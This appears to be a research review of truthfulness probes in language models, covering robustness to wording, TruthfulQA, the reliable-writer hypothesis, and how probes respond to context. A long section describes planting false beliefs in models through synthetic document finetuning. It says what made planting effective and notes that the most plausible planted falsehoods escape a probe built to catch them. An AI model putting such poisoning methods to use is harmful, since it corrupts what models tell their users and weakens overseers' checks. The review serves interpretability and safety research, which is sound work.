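### What a slope of −0.43 means

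Haller and colleagues summarise each decline by fitting a straight line to AUROC against average perplexity. On the simple statements, the slope for Llama 3.1 8B was −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the nonlinear probe and −0.64 for the read-out, so the read-out was the least robust of the three methods in this model. The paper's appendix swaps the figures for the two probes, which makes little difference.

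The slopes are described as standardised, which normally means that perplexity and AUROC are each measured in units of their own standard deviation. Suppose AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.05 across the altered versions. A slope of −0.43 would then mean that a version whose perplexity is one standard deviation above average has an AUROC about 0.43 × 0.05 ≈ 0.02 below average.

That reading can't be right for all their figures. With a single predictor, a slope standardised this way equals the correlation, which can't be below −1, but some of their slopes are as low as −5.30. They must have scaled the slopes differently, but they don't explain how. The slopes therefore show that AUROC falls as perplexity rises, but not how many points it falls for a given increase in perplexity.

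The surprising finding that larger models may be less robust could depend on how robustness is measured. The nonlinear probe's slope of AUROC against perplexity was about −0.45 in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters but −1.53 in the one with 70 billion. But larger models usually have lower perplexity on the same text. If misspellings raise perplexity from 20 to 60 in a small model and from 10 to 30 in a large one, the same fall in AUROC gives the large model a slope twice as steep, unless the scaling corrects for it. The read-out, by contrast, became more robust with size, with its slope moving from −0.71 at 3 billion parameters to −0.37 at 70 billion. The safest conclusion is that larger models aren't reliably more robust.

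The decline is also less widespread than Haller and colleagues suggest. For Gemma-3 4B, the nonlinear slope on the simple statements was −0.07, with a standard error of the same size, and the slope on MMLU was positive.

### Which subjects and alterations do the most damage

Robustness varied a lot between the subjects in MMLU. The table gives five of them, for the nonlinear probe on Llama 3.1 8B.

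| Subject | AUROC on original text | Slope | Average perplexity | Length (sociology = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 0.91 | −0.79 | 15.4 | 1.2 |
| Sociology | 0.80 | −0.57 | 16.0 | 1.0 |
| Electrical engineering | 0.64 | −0.20 | 19.3 | 0.8 |
| High school world history | 0.83 | −2.04 | 8.5 | 10.7 |
| Professional medicine | 0.77 | −2.25 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

World history and sociology start with similar AUROCs, but history declines far more steeply. History also has the lower perplexity, so Haller and colleagues conclude that better coverage in the training text does not make a subject more robust. However, a plausible alternative explanation for the low perplexity is that the history questions come with long passages, whose later words are easier to predict because the model has more context. The low perplexity may therefore be weak evidence of how much history the model has read. Electrical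 engineering looks robust partly because its AUROC starts at 0.64 and can't fall much further before reaching chance.

AUROC also declined when the model knew the answer. When Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly, AUROC started higher but declined at least as steeply as on the full set (−0.67 against −0.53).

Two alterations did not fit the general pattern. Translation left perplexity about the same but made AUROC much lower, so perplexity does not account for everything that makes a statement hard to classify. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the retrained probes. Since a new probe can still separate true negated sentences from false ones, the failure on negated sentences that Levinstein and Herrmann reported lies in the probe they tested.

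### How TruthfulQA tests for repeated falsehoods

Common misconceptions pose the opposite problem to unfamiliar wording, because the wording is ordinary and the false claim is the familiar one. The usual test set is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which was designed to measure "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. More training on the same kind of text should make mistakes in long multiplication rarer, but it could make imitative falsehoods more common.

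TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories including health, law, superstitions and conspiracies. An initial set was tested on the largest GPT-3 model, and the questions it consistently answered correctly were removed, leaving 437. Another 380 were then written using this experience but were not tested on the model. Each question has a set of true reference answers, a set of false ones and a supporting source. A claim counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false even though it is correct within astrology. An answer such as "No comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false.

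In the TruthfulQA paper, the best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models usually did worse than smaller ones in the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model made a true but uninformative remark about glass, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

The selection process could explain part of this, because questions that GPT-3 gets wrong may be confusing. Lin and colleagues tested that by changing one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia with the same grammar. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these questions. Paraphrasing the original questions hardly changed the scores. The decline in truthfulness with size also appeared in GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which they had not used to select questions. These results make it likely that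 false claims in the training text caused many of the errors. However, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) note in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that later work found truthfulness rises again once models are large enough.

Probes trained on TruthfulQA do well on it, as the one from Liu and colleagues did. *DePass* (2025) reports that linear probes often exceed 90% accuracy in the middle and later layers when trained and tested on TruthfulQA and another factual dataset. These probes learned from misconceptions labelled false. In the two-feature example, training on such labels removed common belief from the probe, so these results don't show how a probe trained on cities and translations would do with the same claims.

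The probes may also have learned quirks of the benchmark. Joshi and colleagues point out that many of its questions presuppose something false, and that "no" is often the right answer. A probe that preferred denials would score well without detecting truth. The labels are also slightly noisy. An outside reader chose between a true and a false answer to 100 of the questions and disagreed with Lin and colleagues on 7% of them.

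### Truth as what reliable writers say

Probes find some difference between popular errors and popular truths, which a model could not tell apart if it learned only how often people make a claim. Joshi and colleagues propose that the model learns to tell writers apart. Some sources are right about many subjects and also share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Working out which group a passage comes from helps the model predict the text. The model can then represent "written by a reliable source", which Joshi and colleagues call a truthful persona, and use this to separate true claims from false ones on subjects where it has no other evidence.

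They tested this on Alpaca, an early model trained to follow instructions. They gave it TruthfulQA questions, recorded its activations before it began to answer, and trained a linear probe to predict whether the answer would be truthful. A separate model trained to judge TruthfulQA answers supplied the labels. The probe on the best layer reached about 65% weighted F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the two classes. A probe that read only the fixed instruction before the question did no better than guessing. Reading the end of the finished answer improved the result only slightly.

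Unlike an ordinary truthfulness probe, this one predicts whether the model's answer will be truthful before the model has given it. Joshi and colleagues think the probe probably responds to the question's style or false presuppositions. They report accuracy of up to about 70%, which is only modestly better than always predicting "untruthful". That would be right about 61% of the time, because the same judge counted 61% of Alpaca's answers as untruthful on a sample of 164 questions.

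The probe beat guessing on all but one of the six largest categories, and did much better on economics than on stereotypes. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the reliable group may differ by topic, and that there could be several smaller groups. The gap would fit that suggestion, since there is probably more agreement about what counts as an authority in economics than on claims about nationalities. But the probe's score, weighted F1, also depends on how often the model is wrong. If Alpaca answered 90% of a category untruthfully, a probe that always predicted "untruthful" would score 85% there. The difference between topics is therefore weak evidence about these groups.

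In their second test, they trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to 80% of TruthfulQA. Its truthfulness on the other 20% rose from 39% to 74%, although the two sets of questions covered unrelated facts. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement, which is evidence against the model simply getting better at answering questions. However, on a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of about 11 points on each figure, so much of the gain may be specific to TruthfulQA.

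### A small world of honest and dishonest calculators

Researchers can't remove the reliable group from natural text to see what happens, so Joshi and colleagues built an artificial dataset where they could. It consisted of equations with invented arithmetic operators, each of which had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator might truly mean addition, while some writers used it as subtraction. Each equation began with a token naming its writer. The team trained small language models from scratch on these equations.

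In one version, two writers used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other, each writer was reliable about some operators and unreliable about the rest, and no two writers were reliable about the same operator. Both versions contained true equations for every operator, but only the first had a consistently reliable group.

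Joshi and colleagues then trained a probe on half the operators to predict whether the model would complete an equation truthfully, and tested it on the other half. The probe scored higher when a reliable group existed, and its results varied widely from run to run without one. This supports the idea that a general truth direction depends on who wrote the training text as well as what it contains.

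In a further experiment, the researchers used a model whose training data included a reliable group of writers. They trained two probes on a random sample of equations, one to predict the true result and the other the false result, and tested both on an operator that some writers had never used in that data. The probes' accuracies were between 79% and 100%, compared with less than 48% for unrelated results. The model seems to compute both answers and then choose one according to the writer. If natural language works similarly, the activations may contain the truth even when the model repeats a misconception.

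Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial world is easier than real text in two ways. Its writers are named, whereas a model trained on real text has to infer the source from style and content, and its reliable writers agree on nearly everything.

### What happens when reliable writers share an error

Real experts sometimes repeat the same mistake. For a long time, school textbooks printed a map of the tongue with separate areas for sweet, sour, salty and bitter, although all these areas can detect all four tastes. A short calculation shows what the hypothesis predicts for such cases.

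Suppose a probe detects only which group of writers a statement sounds like. Let r be the share of reliable writers on the subject who assert a claim, with the rest denying it, and let u be the share of unreliable writers who assert it. The evidence that the claim gives for a reliable writer is the logarithm of the ratio of these shares:

score of the claim = ln(r / u), and score of its denial = ln((1 − r) / (1 − u)).

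A positive score means that the probe classifies the statement as true. The shares in the table are invented.

| Claim | r | u | Score of the claim | Score of its denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | 95% | 70% | 0.31 | −1.79 |
| Misconception that reliable writers usually correct | 30% | 80% | −0.98 | 1.25 |
| Error that both groups share equally | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Error that is most common among reliable writers | 90% | 60% | 0.41 | −1.39 |

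The probe correctly classifies the usual kind of misconception as false, even if most text repeats it. It does so, for example, when unreliable writers produce 80% of the text on the subject, so that 70% of all statements about it assert the false claim. The hypothesis thus explains why models don't simply treat the majority claim as true.

The probe has no basis for telling an error from the truth if both groups make that error equally often. If reliable writers make it more often, the probe scores the error as true, and with these numbers it scores higher than an ordinary truth. A small case of this occurred in the arithmetic world, in the version without a reliable group. The model gave false answers for the most truthful new writer when it met an operator it had never seen that writer use. Joshi and colleagues explain that the most similar writer in the training data was wrong about that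 operator, so the model repeated the mistake for the new writer.

When a misconception is common but some of the training text gives the right answer, the model may have stored that answer, and a probe trained on correct labels for similar misconceptions might find it. Joshi and colleagues expect a model to fail where its training text contains no true statements on the matter.

A probe that tracks common belief would fail on both popular misconceptions and textbook errors, while one that tracks what reliable writers say should fail only on the textbook errors. Comparing AUROC on a set of misconceptions and a set of textbook errors, matched for how often each false claim appears, would therefore be a good test of the hypothesis that a probe tracks reliable writers.

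### Choosing between what is true and what sounds true

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models at many stages of their training on 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. The models came from OLMo3 and Apertus, two families whose developers have released checkpoints, or versions saved during training. Each prompt began with easy labelled examples, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan" with the answer "False", and then gave the model a surprising truth or a misconception to judge.

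The model's success at this rose and fell sharply between training checkpoints, even after trillions of tokens. Wen and colleagues show these results only as curves, but they give figures for a related test in which the easy examples can lead the model to continue a sequence of numbers instead of doing the sum. OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. A single further training step hardly changed the model's behaviour, so the swings are not step-to-step noise. Wen and colleagues think that general methods and shallow shortcuts compete for limited capacity in the model, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which the model uses.

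The prompts are ambiguous in the same way as a probe's ordinary training data. In every easy example, what is true and what sounds true are the same, so "say what is true" and "say what sounds true" fit the examples equally well. A model that has the correct information about Mercury could still follow the second rule, so a failure here may come from following the wrong rule rather than from missing knowledge.

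The swings could also have a simpler cause, a drift towards answering "True". The correct answer is "True" for every surprising truth and "False" for every misconception, so this drift would improve the model's results on the first set and worsen them on the second. An AUROC calculated over both sets together would not change with such a drift. The swings remained when Wen and colleagues repeated the analysis with the difference in probability between the correct and incorrect answers, but a drift would affect that measure too.

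Most importantly, the experiment measures the model's answers rather than the accuracy of probes. When a checkpoint starts to call misconceptions true, its activations may still represent the truth, as they did in the arithmetic models, or they may represent it less clearly. Training a probe at each checkpoint would show which is happening. Until someone does this, the result is a reason to retest a probe whenever its model is trained further, even if the model's benchmark scores haven't changed.

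### How often a fact appears in training text

How often an entity or fact appears in the training text is the most direct measure of its familiarity, but probe researchers have largely neglected it. A non-exhaustive search found no studies that split a truthfulness probe's accuracy by this frequency.

Models fairly consistently answer questions about common facts more accurately than questions about rare ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, in every language tested and from early in training. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia-12B's accuracy rises with both the frequency of the entity and the frequency of the particular name used for it in the question, although the entity's frequency is the better predictor.

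The order in which a sentence mentions two things can affect how readily a model recognises a fact. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared facts with their logical inversions, such as "A is the parent of B" and "B is the child of A". When one of the two was common in OLMo's training text and the other rare, OLMo recognised the fact more readily with the common one as the subject. The difference disappeared when both were common. A set of statements that always begins with a famous name may therefore give overly favourable results.

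The effect of popularity may be weaker in some current models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided entities into three groups by their number of statements in Wikidata, a public database of facts. It found that the effect of popularity differed among GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout. However, Wikidata entries are only a rough guide to what is in a model's training data.

The closest evidence about activations comes from Haller and colleagues. For an OLMo model, they replaced perplexity with counts of six-token sequences in its training text, and AUROC again fell as the sequences became rarer. But they compared whole versions of a dataset, such as the misspelled version with the original, so the counts measure how common the wording is. Results could be quite different for a rare fact in common wording.

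Frequency in the training text could mislead a probe in two ways. If a fact is so rare that the model never learned it, true and false statements about it should score alike, with an AUROC near 0.5. If the probe uses frequency as a cue, it will rank true statements above false ones when the true option is the more frequent one, and below them when it is less frequent. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of an OLMo model and found a correlation of 0.62 between a country's mentions and its area, both on a logarithmic scale. A model can therefore do fairly well by calling the more frequently mentioned country the larger one, and a probe trained on such comparisons could learn the same shortcut. Comparing Kazakhstan with France would reveal it, since Kazakhstan is several times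 larger but appears far less often in English text.

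## False facts planted by further training

The training text behind a real misconception is hard to study because nobody knows how many documents repeat the flat-Earth story, for example, how many correct it, or which of them affected the model. Researchers can instead write false documents and train a finished model on them, so that they know which falsehood the training text contains and how often. After such training, ordinary probes usually classify the planted falsehood as true, and even a probe trained to catch planted falsehoods misses the most plausible ones. This method is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on misinformation in training text, but it exposes the model to one false account far more heavily than ordinary text does.

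### How to plant a falsehood

Synthetic document finetuning is further training on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to plant 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one claim per copy of the model. They sorted the claims into four classes by plausibility:

- After-cutoff events date from after the model's training text ends, so nothing it has read contradicts them. One example is that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies, in January 2025. It actually joined that month.
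- Before-cutoff events are conceivable but false versions of recent news, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022.
- Subtle falsehoods are technical claims that sound plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Egregious falsehoods contradict basic knowledge. One is that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

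For each claim, Slocum and colleagues started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then generated document types, such as news articles and textbooks, and wrote 40,000 documents of these types, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and put a short tag before each synthetic one. Without these two precautions, the trained model tended to mention the planted claim in answers to unrelated questions.

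Slocum and colleagues compared this with two methods that need less computation. For prompting, the language model Claude wrote 20 system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) that asserted the claim as convincingly as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For direct weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes a small part of the model so that it links a subject to a new object, for example cake baking to 450°F instead of 350°F. Editing did poorly throughout, often planting one detail of a story without the rest.

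The finetuned models used most planted claims in tasks that did not mention them, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also kept most of the claims when told that they had been finetuned on something false, and through four rounds of argument with another model. Models given the claims in a prompt often gave them up. Egregious claims were less stable even after finetuning. For example, one model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a passage.

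### What an ordinary probe finds

Slocum and colleagues trained a logistic probe on the last token at layer 35 of each altered model, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge quiz questions. Each question describes something, such as a Colombian airline, and asks which of two categories it belongs to. The probe also worked on the simple statements that Marks and Tegmark had used. Slocum and colleagues then applied the probe to 40 two-choice questions about each planted claim, presenting each question once with the planted answer and once with the original answer.

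A question counts as a success for the planted claim only if the probe classifies the falsehood as true and the original truth as false. A probe that guessed at random would meet both conditions on 25% of questions, and one that classified everything as true would never meet them. A question does not count if the falsehood scores higher than the truth but both scores are on the same side of the threshold. A high success rate therefore means that the falsehood has replaced the truth, not just that the model has become worse at distinguishing true from false claims about the subject.

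After finetuning, the rate was high for most claims in every class except the egregious one, where it was lower for the most extreme claims. How plausible a claim was beforehand seems to explain much of the difference between claims. The probability that the unaltered model gave to the false option predicted how well the planting worked, judging by the models' answers, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures.

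The after-cutoff results are less informative than they look. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events and planted the less surprising claim that they never happened, so the model's answers already favoured many of the falsehoods without further training. Their appendix also describes three of the five events much as they really occurred, including the attacks on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025. This may be an error in the list, but if the training documents did say those events happened, a probe that classified them as true was correct.

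When a probe classifies a planted falsehood as true, the most likely explanation is that the model is wrong, since its answers assert the falsehood too. It is less clear what the probe detects. In its training questions, the true answer is nearly always the one the model would choose, so the probe could have learned to detect whether the answer shown matches the one the model was about to give. It would then add little to what the model's answers already show. A test with ordinary conversational sentences could have helped settle this, and the probe did classify planted claims as true less often there. However, it also classified many of the falsehoods as true in the unaltered model, so it probably doesn't work well on conversational sentences.

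### Falsehoods in the prompt

The standard probe also scored the false claims as true at a high rate when models were only prompted with them, even though prompted models abandon the claims easily. When Slocum and colleagues added an instruction to doubt what the model had been taught, this rate fell more for prompted models than for finetuned ones. A score of "true" may therefore reflect what the current text presents as true, even if what the model would assert elsewhere has not changed.

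Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, compared prompting and finetuning with a different instrument, the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation in a middle layer would make more likely at the end of the model:

word scores ≈ U · norm(J·h).

Here h is the activation, J is a matrix fitted to map h to the last layer, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and U is the matrix that turns the model's last vector into word scores. Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up while Qwen3-8B processed text asserting a false claim.

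The original model produced these words far more strongly when its prompt contained the false claim than when it didn't. A model finetuned on the claim did not show this increase, although it still registered other falsehoods as false. Finetuning therefore seems to remove a signal of falsity that remains when the claim is only in the prompt.

This doesn't directly contradict the standard probe's results, because the models and prompts were different. Slocum and colleagues selected the most convincing of 20 prompts, while Sutradhar and Roger put the claim between two tags. The lens results also call for caution for two reasons. Sutradhar and Roger fitted the lens on the original model, so it may be less accurate after finetuning. And because the original model wouldn't assert the claim by itself, they had it process text from a model that would. The second problem is less serious because they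 found similar results when they applied the lens only to the prompt.

They also trained a model to accept any claim placed between the tags, using documents that each followed a tagged claim. On simple questions about claims absent from training, the "belief rate" (the share of answers that use a claim without attributing it to the prompt) rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.86 after training on 10,000 claims. The lens then showed little sign of falsity for a new false claim in the tags. So a model can learn to treat a prompt as a source of facts, and a probe used on such a model might simply reflect the claims in the prompt.

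Planting a single claim can also have wider effects. Sutradhar and Roger asked a model whether 24 real and 24 fictional things were real or fictional, and compared the average probability of "real" for the two groups. Finetuning on one false fact reduced the difference. Some apparent belief in a planted claim could therefore be a weaker ability to distinguish real things from fictional ones. The strict measure that Slocum and colleagues used partly guards against this, since it also requires the probe to classify the original truth as false.

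### A probe trained to catch planted falsehoods

The standard probe learned only from ordinary facts, so it might miss some remaining trace of the truth. To look for one, Slocum and colleagues trained an "adversarial" probe on planted claims with the correct labels. They planted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths together in Llama 3.1 8B, using the same kind of documents for both, and added 20 unplanted facts to the probe's dataset. For each of the 60 claims, they trained a probe on layer-15 activations for the other 59 and tested it on the one left out.

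The planted truths prevent a probe from succeeding by treating every claim from recent synthetic documents as false, because that rule would fail on a third of the facts. The 20 facts that were not planted require the probe to still work on the model's ordinary knowledge.

The probe detected most of the falsehoods, but it missed all of those from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. The table compares the two kinds of probe on claims planted by finetuning.

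| Class of falsehood | Standard probe, Llama 3.3 70B | Adversarial probe, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| After-cutoff event | Usually classified as true | Missed all five |
| Before-cutoff event | Usually classified as true | Missed three of five |
| Subtle | Usually classified as true | Caught |
| Egregious | Mixed, with the most extreme claims resisting | Caught |

When Slocum and colleagues left out the planted truths, the probe could use the shortcut and caught more of the before-cutoff falsehoods, but it still largely missed two of the five.

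They conclude that the most plausible planted falsehoods are "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge, meaning that no direction separates them. The experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that a direction learned from 59 other facts doesn't separate them. A trace of the truth about one event could still lie along a direction specific to that event. Ying and colleagues found similarly specific directions after erasing the shared ones. This would be difficult to test, because a probe trained only on questions about Dustin Johnson could learn the answer rather than how to detect truth.

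The after-cutoff misses are also unsurprising, because the model's training data didn't include the true account, so its activations contain nothing about it for a probe to find. The three before-cutoff misses are more interesting, because the original training text should have covered those events. But there are only three, and some events in this class are obscure. One of the falsehoods is that Jedek, a language of the Malay Peninsula, died out in 2022. The model may never have learned the truth about some of these events, even if it was in the training text.

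Slocum and colleagues point out that catching a falsehood doesn't show that the model disbelieves it either. The probe may have detected a trace of the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that models finetuned on a narrow subject, including ones with planted false facts, carry signs of that subject in their activations even on the first few words of unrelated web text. Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed these signs. To save computation, Slocum and colleagues left out ordinary web documents when they planted the 40 claims in the smaller model. This may have made the falsehoods easier to catch than they would be in the larger models, so the probe's results are stronger evidence where it missed a falsehood than where it caught one.

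### Truth and normality

To find out what the adversarial probe relied on, Slocum and colleagues trained a difference-of-means version on all 60 facts. They compared its direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers label each feature by reading the passages that activate it. The table shows six of the 20 features most closely aligned with the probe. A positive value means the feature raises the truth score.

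| What activates the feature | Alignment with the probe |
|---|---|
| False claims about geography and history | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and unsupported beliefs | −0.29 |
| Impossible or hypothetical scenarios | −0.26 |
| Traditional or cautious choices | 0.31 |
| True-or-false labels and other categories | 0.33 |
| Statistically normal cases and some majority social traits | 0.34 |

A truth probe should respond to the features for false claims, but the two features for tradition and normality are confounds. If an activation contains an amount a of a feature with direction f, the feature adds a·(θ·f) to the score. One unit of "normal" therefore raises the truth score about as much as one unit of "false geography" lowers it.

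Slocum and colleagues trace this to the synthetic documents, which use words expressing surprise much more often than web text does. Documents written to support a false claim tend to present it as a remarkable discovery, so a lack of surprised language becomes a sign of truth. Documents that plant true claims would cancel this effect only if they used such language equally often, and there is less reason for them to do so.

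A probe may therefore score statements about unconventional people or customs too low. For example, a probe that gives higher scores to normal-sounding claims would lower the score of the true statement that some societies have allowed a woman to have several husbands, and raise the score of the false statement that every society has restricted marriage to couples.

This bias is a hypothesis, since Slocum and colleagues didn't test the probe on such statements. The cultural interpretation of the "normal" feature also rests on little evidence. Of the three passages they print for it, two are about unusual data points in machine learning, and only one is about a social trait, gender identity. A feature that responds strongly to outliers in data would not much affect how the probe classifies statements about marriage. They also didn't analyse the standard probe this way, so it may not share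 the problem. The same cause could easily affect other probes, though, because the false statements a language model invents may also be odd.

### From planted facts to ordinary training text

The most obvious difference between these experiments and ordinary training is how concentrated the false documents are. The synthetic documents for one claim amount to about 20 million tokens, and half the documents in the finetuning mix assert it. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the same documents would make up 0.0002% of the text. They would also be scattered among documents that contradict them, whereas in finetuning they all agree and come at the end of training.

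Slocum and colleagues revised a set of poor synthetic documents in different ways. They found that making the documents consistent with the false story, and having them assert it more directly, helped plant it far more than making them realistic did. Real misinformation is rarely so consistent. The number of documents also matters, since the models usually began to assert the claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 of them.

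Another difference could make falsehoods easier to learn in ordinary training. Finetuning has to override the truth that a finished model has already learned about most subjects, while a model early in its training has no settled answer yet. If the success of planting depends on how plausible a claim is given what the model has already learned, a model may learn falsehoods more easily when it is trained on them before the truth.

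Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, invented ones or none at all also made almost no difference to how much the models believed the planted facts. Opening every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false reduced belief only in the egregious claims. These results do not necessarily contradict the hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues that models learn which writers are reliable, because identifying the writer helps a model only if writers disagree, and every synthetic document in these experiments asserted the same version of the facts.

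*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) came closer to natural conditions by using real Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, and 24 of them had been charged over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 such passages, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens, and the rest was ordinary text. They trained other copies of the model with corrected versions of the posts or neutral text in the same positions.

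Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 summaries, briefings and similar answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. So models can learn to assert a false claim even when it fills less than half of the training documents. However, a share of 1.76% is still much larger than any single rumour would have in ordinary training text, and the posts came after the model's main training.

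Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others repeated the story with a different number, such as 13 arrests. To test the number and the story separately, Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that combined either the correct number, 24, or 183 with a description of either "arrests for arson" or charges. The passages about arrests led to false claims of arrests in 58.3% of answers when the passages gave 24 and in 66.7% when they gave 183. The passages about charges never led to such claims.

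The choice of test statement therefore matters. A probe might correctly classify "Police arrested 183 people for arson" as false because the number is wrong, even though the model still represents the arson story as true. Tian and Rizoiu studied only the models' answers and answer probabilities, so we don't yet know what a probe would find. Testing the number and the story in separate statements would show which of them the model has learned.

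To study what happens when true statements remain in the training text, they also taught models false capitals, either replacing the true statements with false ones or adding the false ones beside them. They then trained the models on the correct capitals and tested them in a guessing game. The model answers seven questions about whether a country's capital is among four named cities, and a fixed rule uses the answers to choose one of eight cities.

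Correction made the models that had read false statements in place of the true ones prefer the right capital again in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But in the game, these models chose the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. After the same correction, models that had read only true statements scored 88.4% in the game, and those that had read the false statements alongside the true ones scored 82.7%.

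Competition from true statements may therefore limit the lasting damage, which would be reassuring for training on ordinary text. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, such as how the false capitals were assigned to countries. Tian and Rizoiu say they still need to vary these factors one at a time.

They also found large changes that a simple true-or-false test would miss. For the capitals that a small Qwen model still got right after false training, the right answer's average advantage over the planted one had fallen from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token. Similarly, the score of an egregious claim that the standard probe still classifies as false may have moved most of the way to the threshold, so the change in score is more informative than the classification.

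The results for planted facts probably apply best to subjects on which most of the available text repeats one plausible error, such as a local rumour or a mistake in an obscure technical field. They apply less well to famous misconceptions, because the training text also contains many corrections. Researchers could test this directly by mixing text about an invented event into a model's main training, keeping the total amount of that text fixed while varying the share of false accounts from almost none to almost all. They could then use a probe trained on unrelated facts to find the share, if any, at which the false account starts to score as true.

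## Beliefs of other periods and other speakers

The documents that plant a falsehood all give the same account, while ordinary training text contains conflicting accounts from people of different periods and convictions. Because a model can continue a text in the voice of any of these people, a probe's score might reflect what the model treats as true, the opinion of a character in the text, or what people believed in the period it describes. Experiments with historical characters suggest that a model can play someone who holds an outdated theory while a probe still scores the theory as false. This result is less clear after more intensive training, and probe scores for disputed present-day claims can change a lot when a prompt names a political side.

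### A character's opinion

Early evidence that a probe can detect someone else's opinion came from probes trained without labels. Farquhar and colleagues gave the model Chinchilla-70B film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and said that Alice thought the review was either positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. Logistic probes trained with labels still predicted the sentiment well.

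In a second experiment, the model had to identify the topic of a text without being given Alice's opinion of it. The prompt included examples in which Alice answered correctly, except about companies, where she always gave the wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 probes with the method of Burns and colleagues, varying only the random starting values. On texts about companies, almost half of these probes predicted the answer Alice would give, although they did well on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly identified the right topic.

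Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may not have detected Alice's beliefs. In the first experiment, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the last word of the text, "positive" or "negative", matches the word used for Alice's opinion. In the second, it could succeed by picking out whichever answer the examples make most likely. Farquhar and colleagues still expect models to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, because doing so would help predict internet text.

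A model can represent two points of view at once. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that linear probes could recover both what a story's main character believes and what an all-knowing observer would believe, and that the observer's belief was easier to recover. Training labels can determine which belief a probe tracks, but only if the character is wrong in some of the training stories.

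### How earlier text changes a score

The text before a claim can change a probe's score even if it mentions no one's opinion. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed relevant facts before answers to school science questions. For a question about when New York has its shortest days, the facts were that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter. In Llama-2-7B, a logistic probe trained without such facts gave the answers an average probability of 0.50 when they stood alone. With the facts included, the average was 0.78 for answers they supported and 0.24 for answers they contradicted.

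That is how a probe should respond to relevant information, but irrelevant text also changed the scores. Schouten and colleagues measured this with the ratio

|p(answer after irrelevant text) − p(answer alone)| / |p(answer after relevant facts) − p(answer alone)|.

For the same probe, the ratio averaged 1.04 when random characters replaced the relevant facts and 0.90 when unrelated facts replaced them, so random characters changed a score about as much as relevant facts did. The ratios were lower, at 0.52 and 0.58, for the most accurate logistic probe trained on examples that included relevant facts.

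Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may also make it more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when these conflict with the model's own assessment. In the later layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo-7B, the scores depended more than in the version without this training on whether the text called an earlier statement correct or incorrect.

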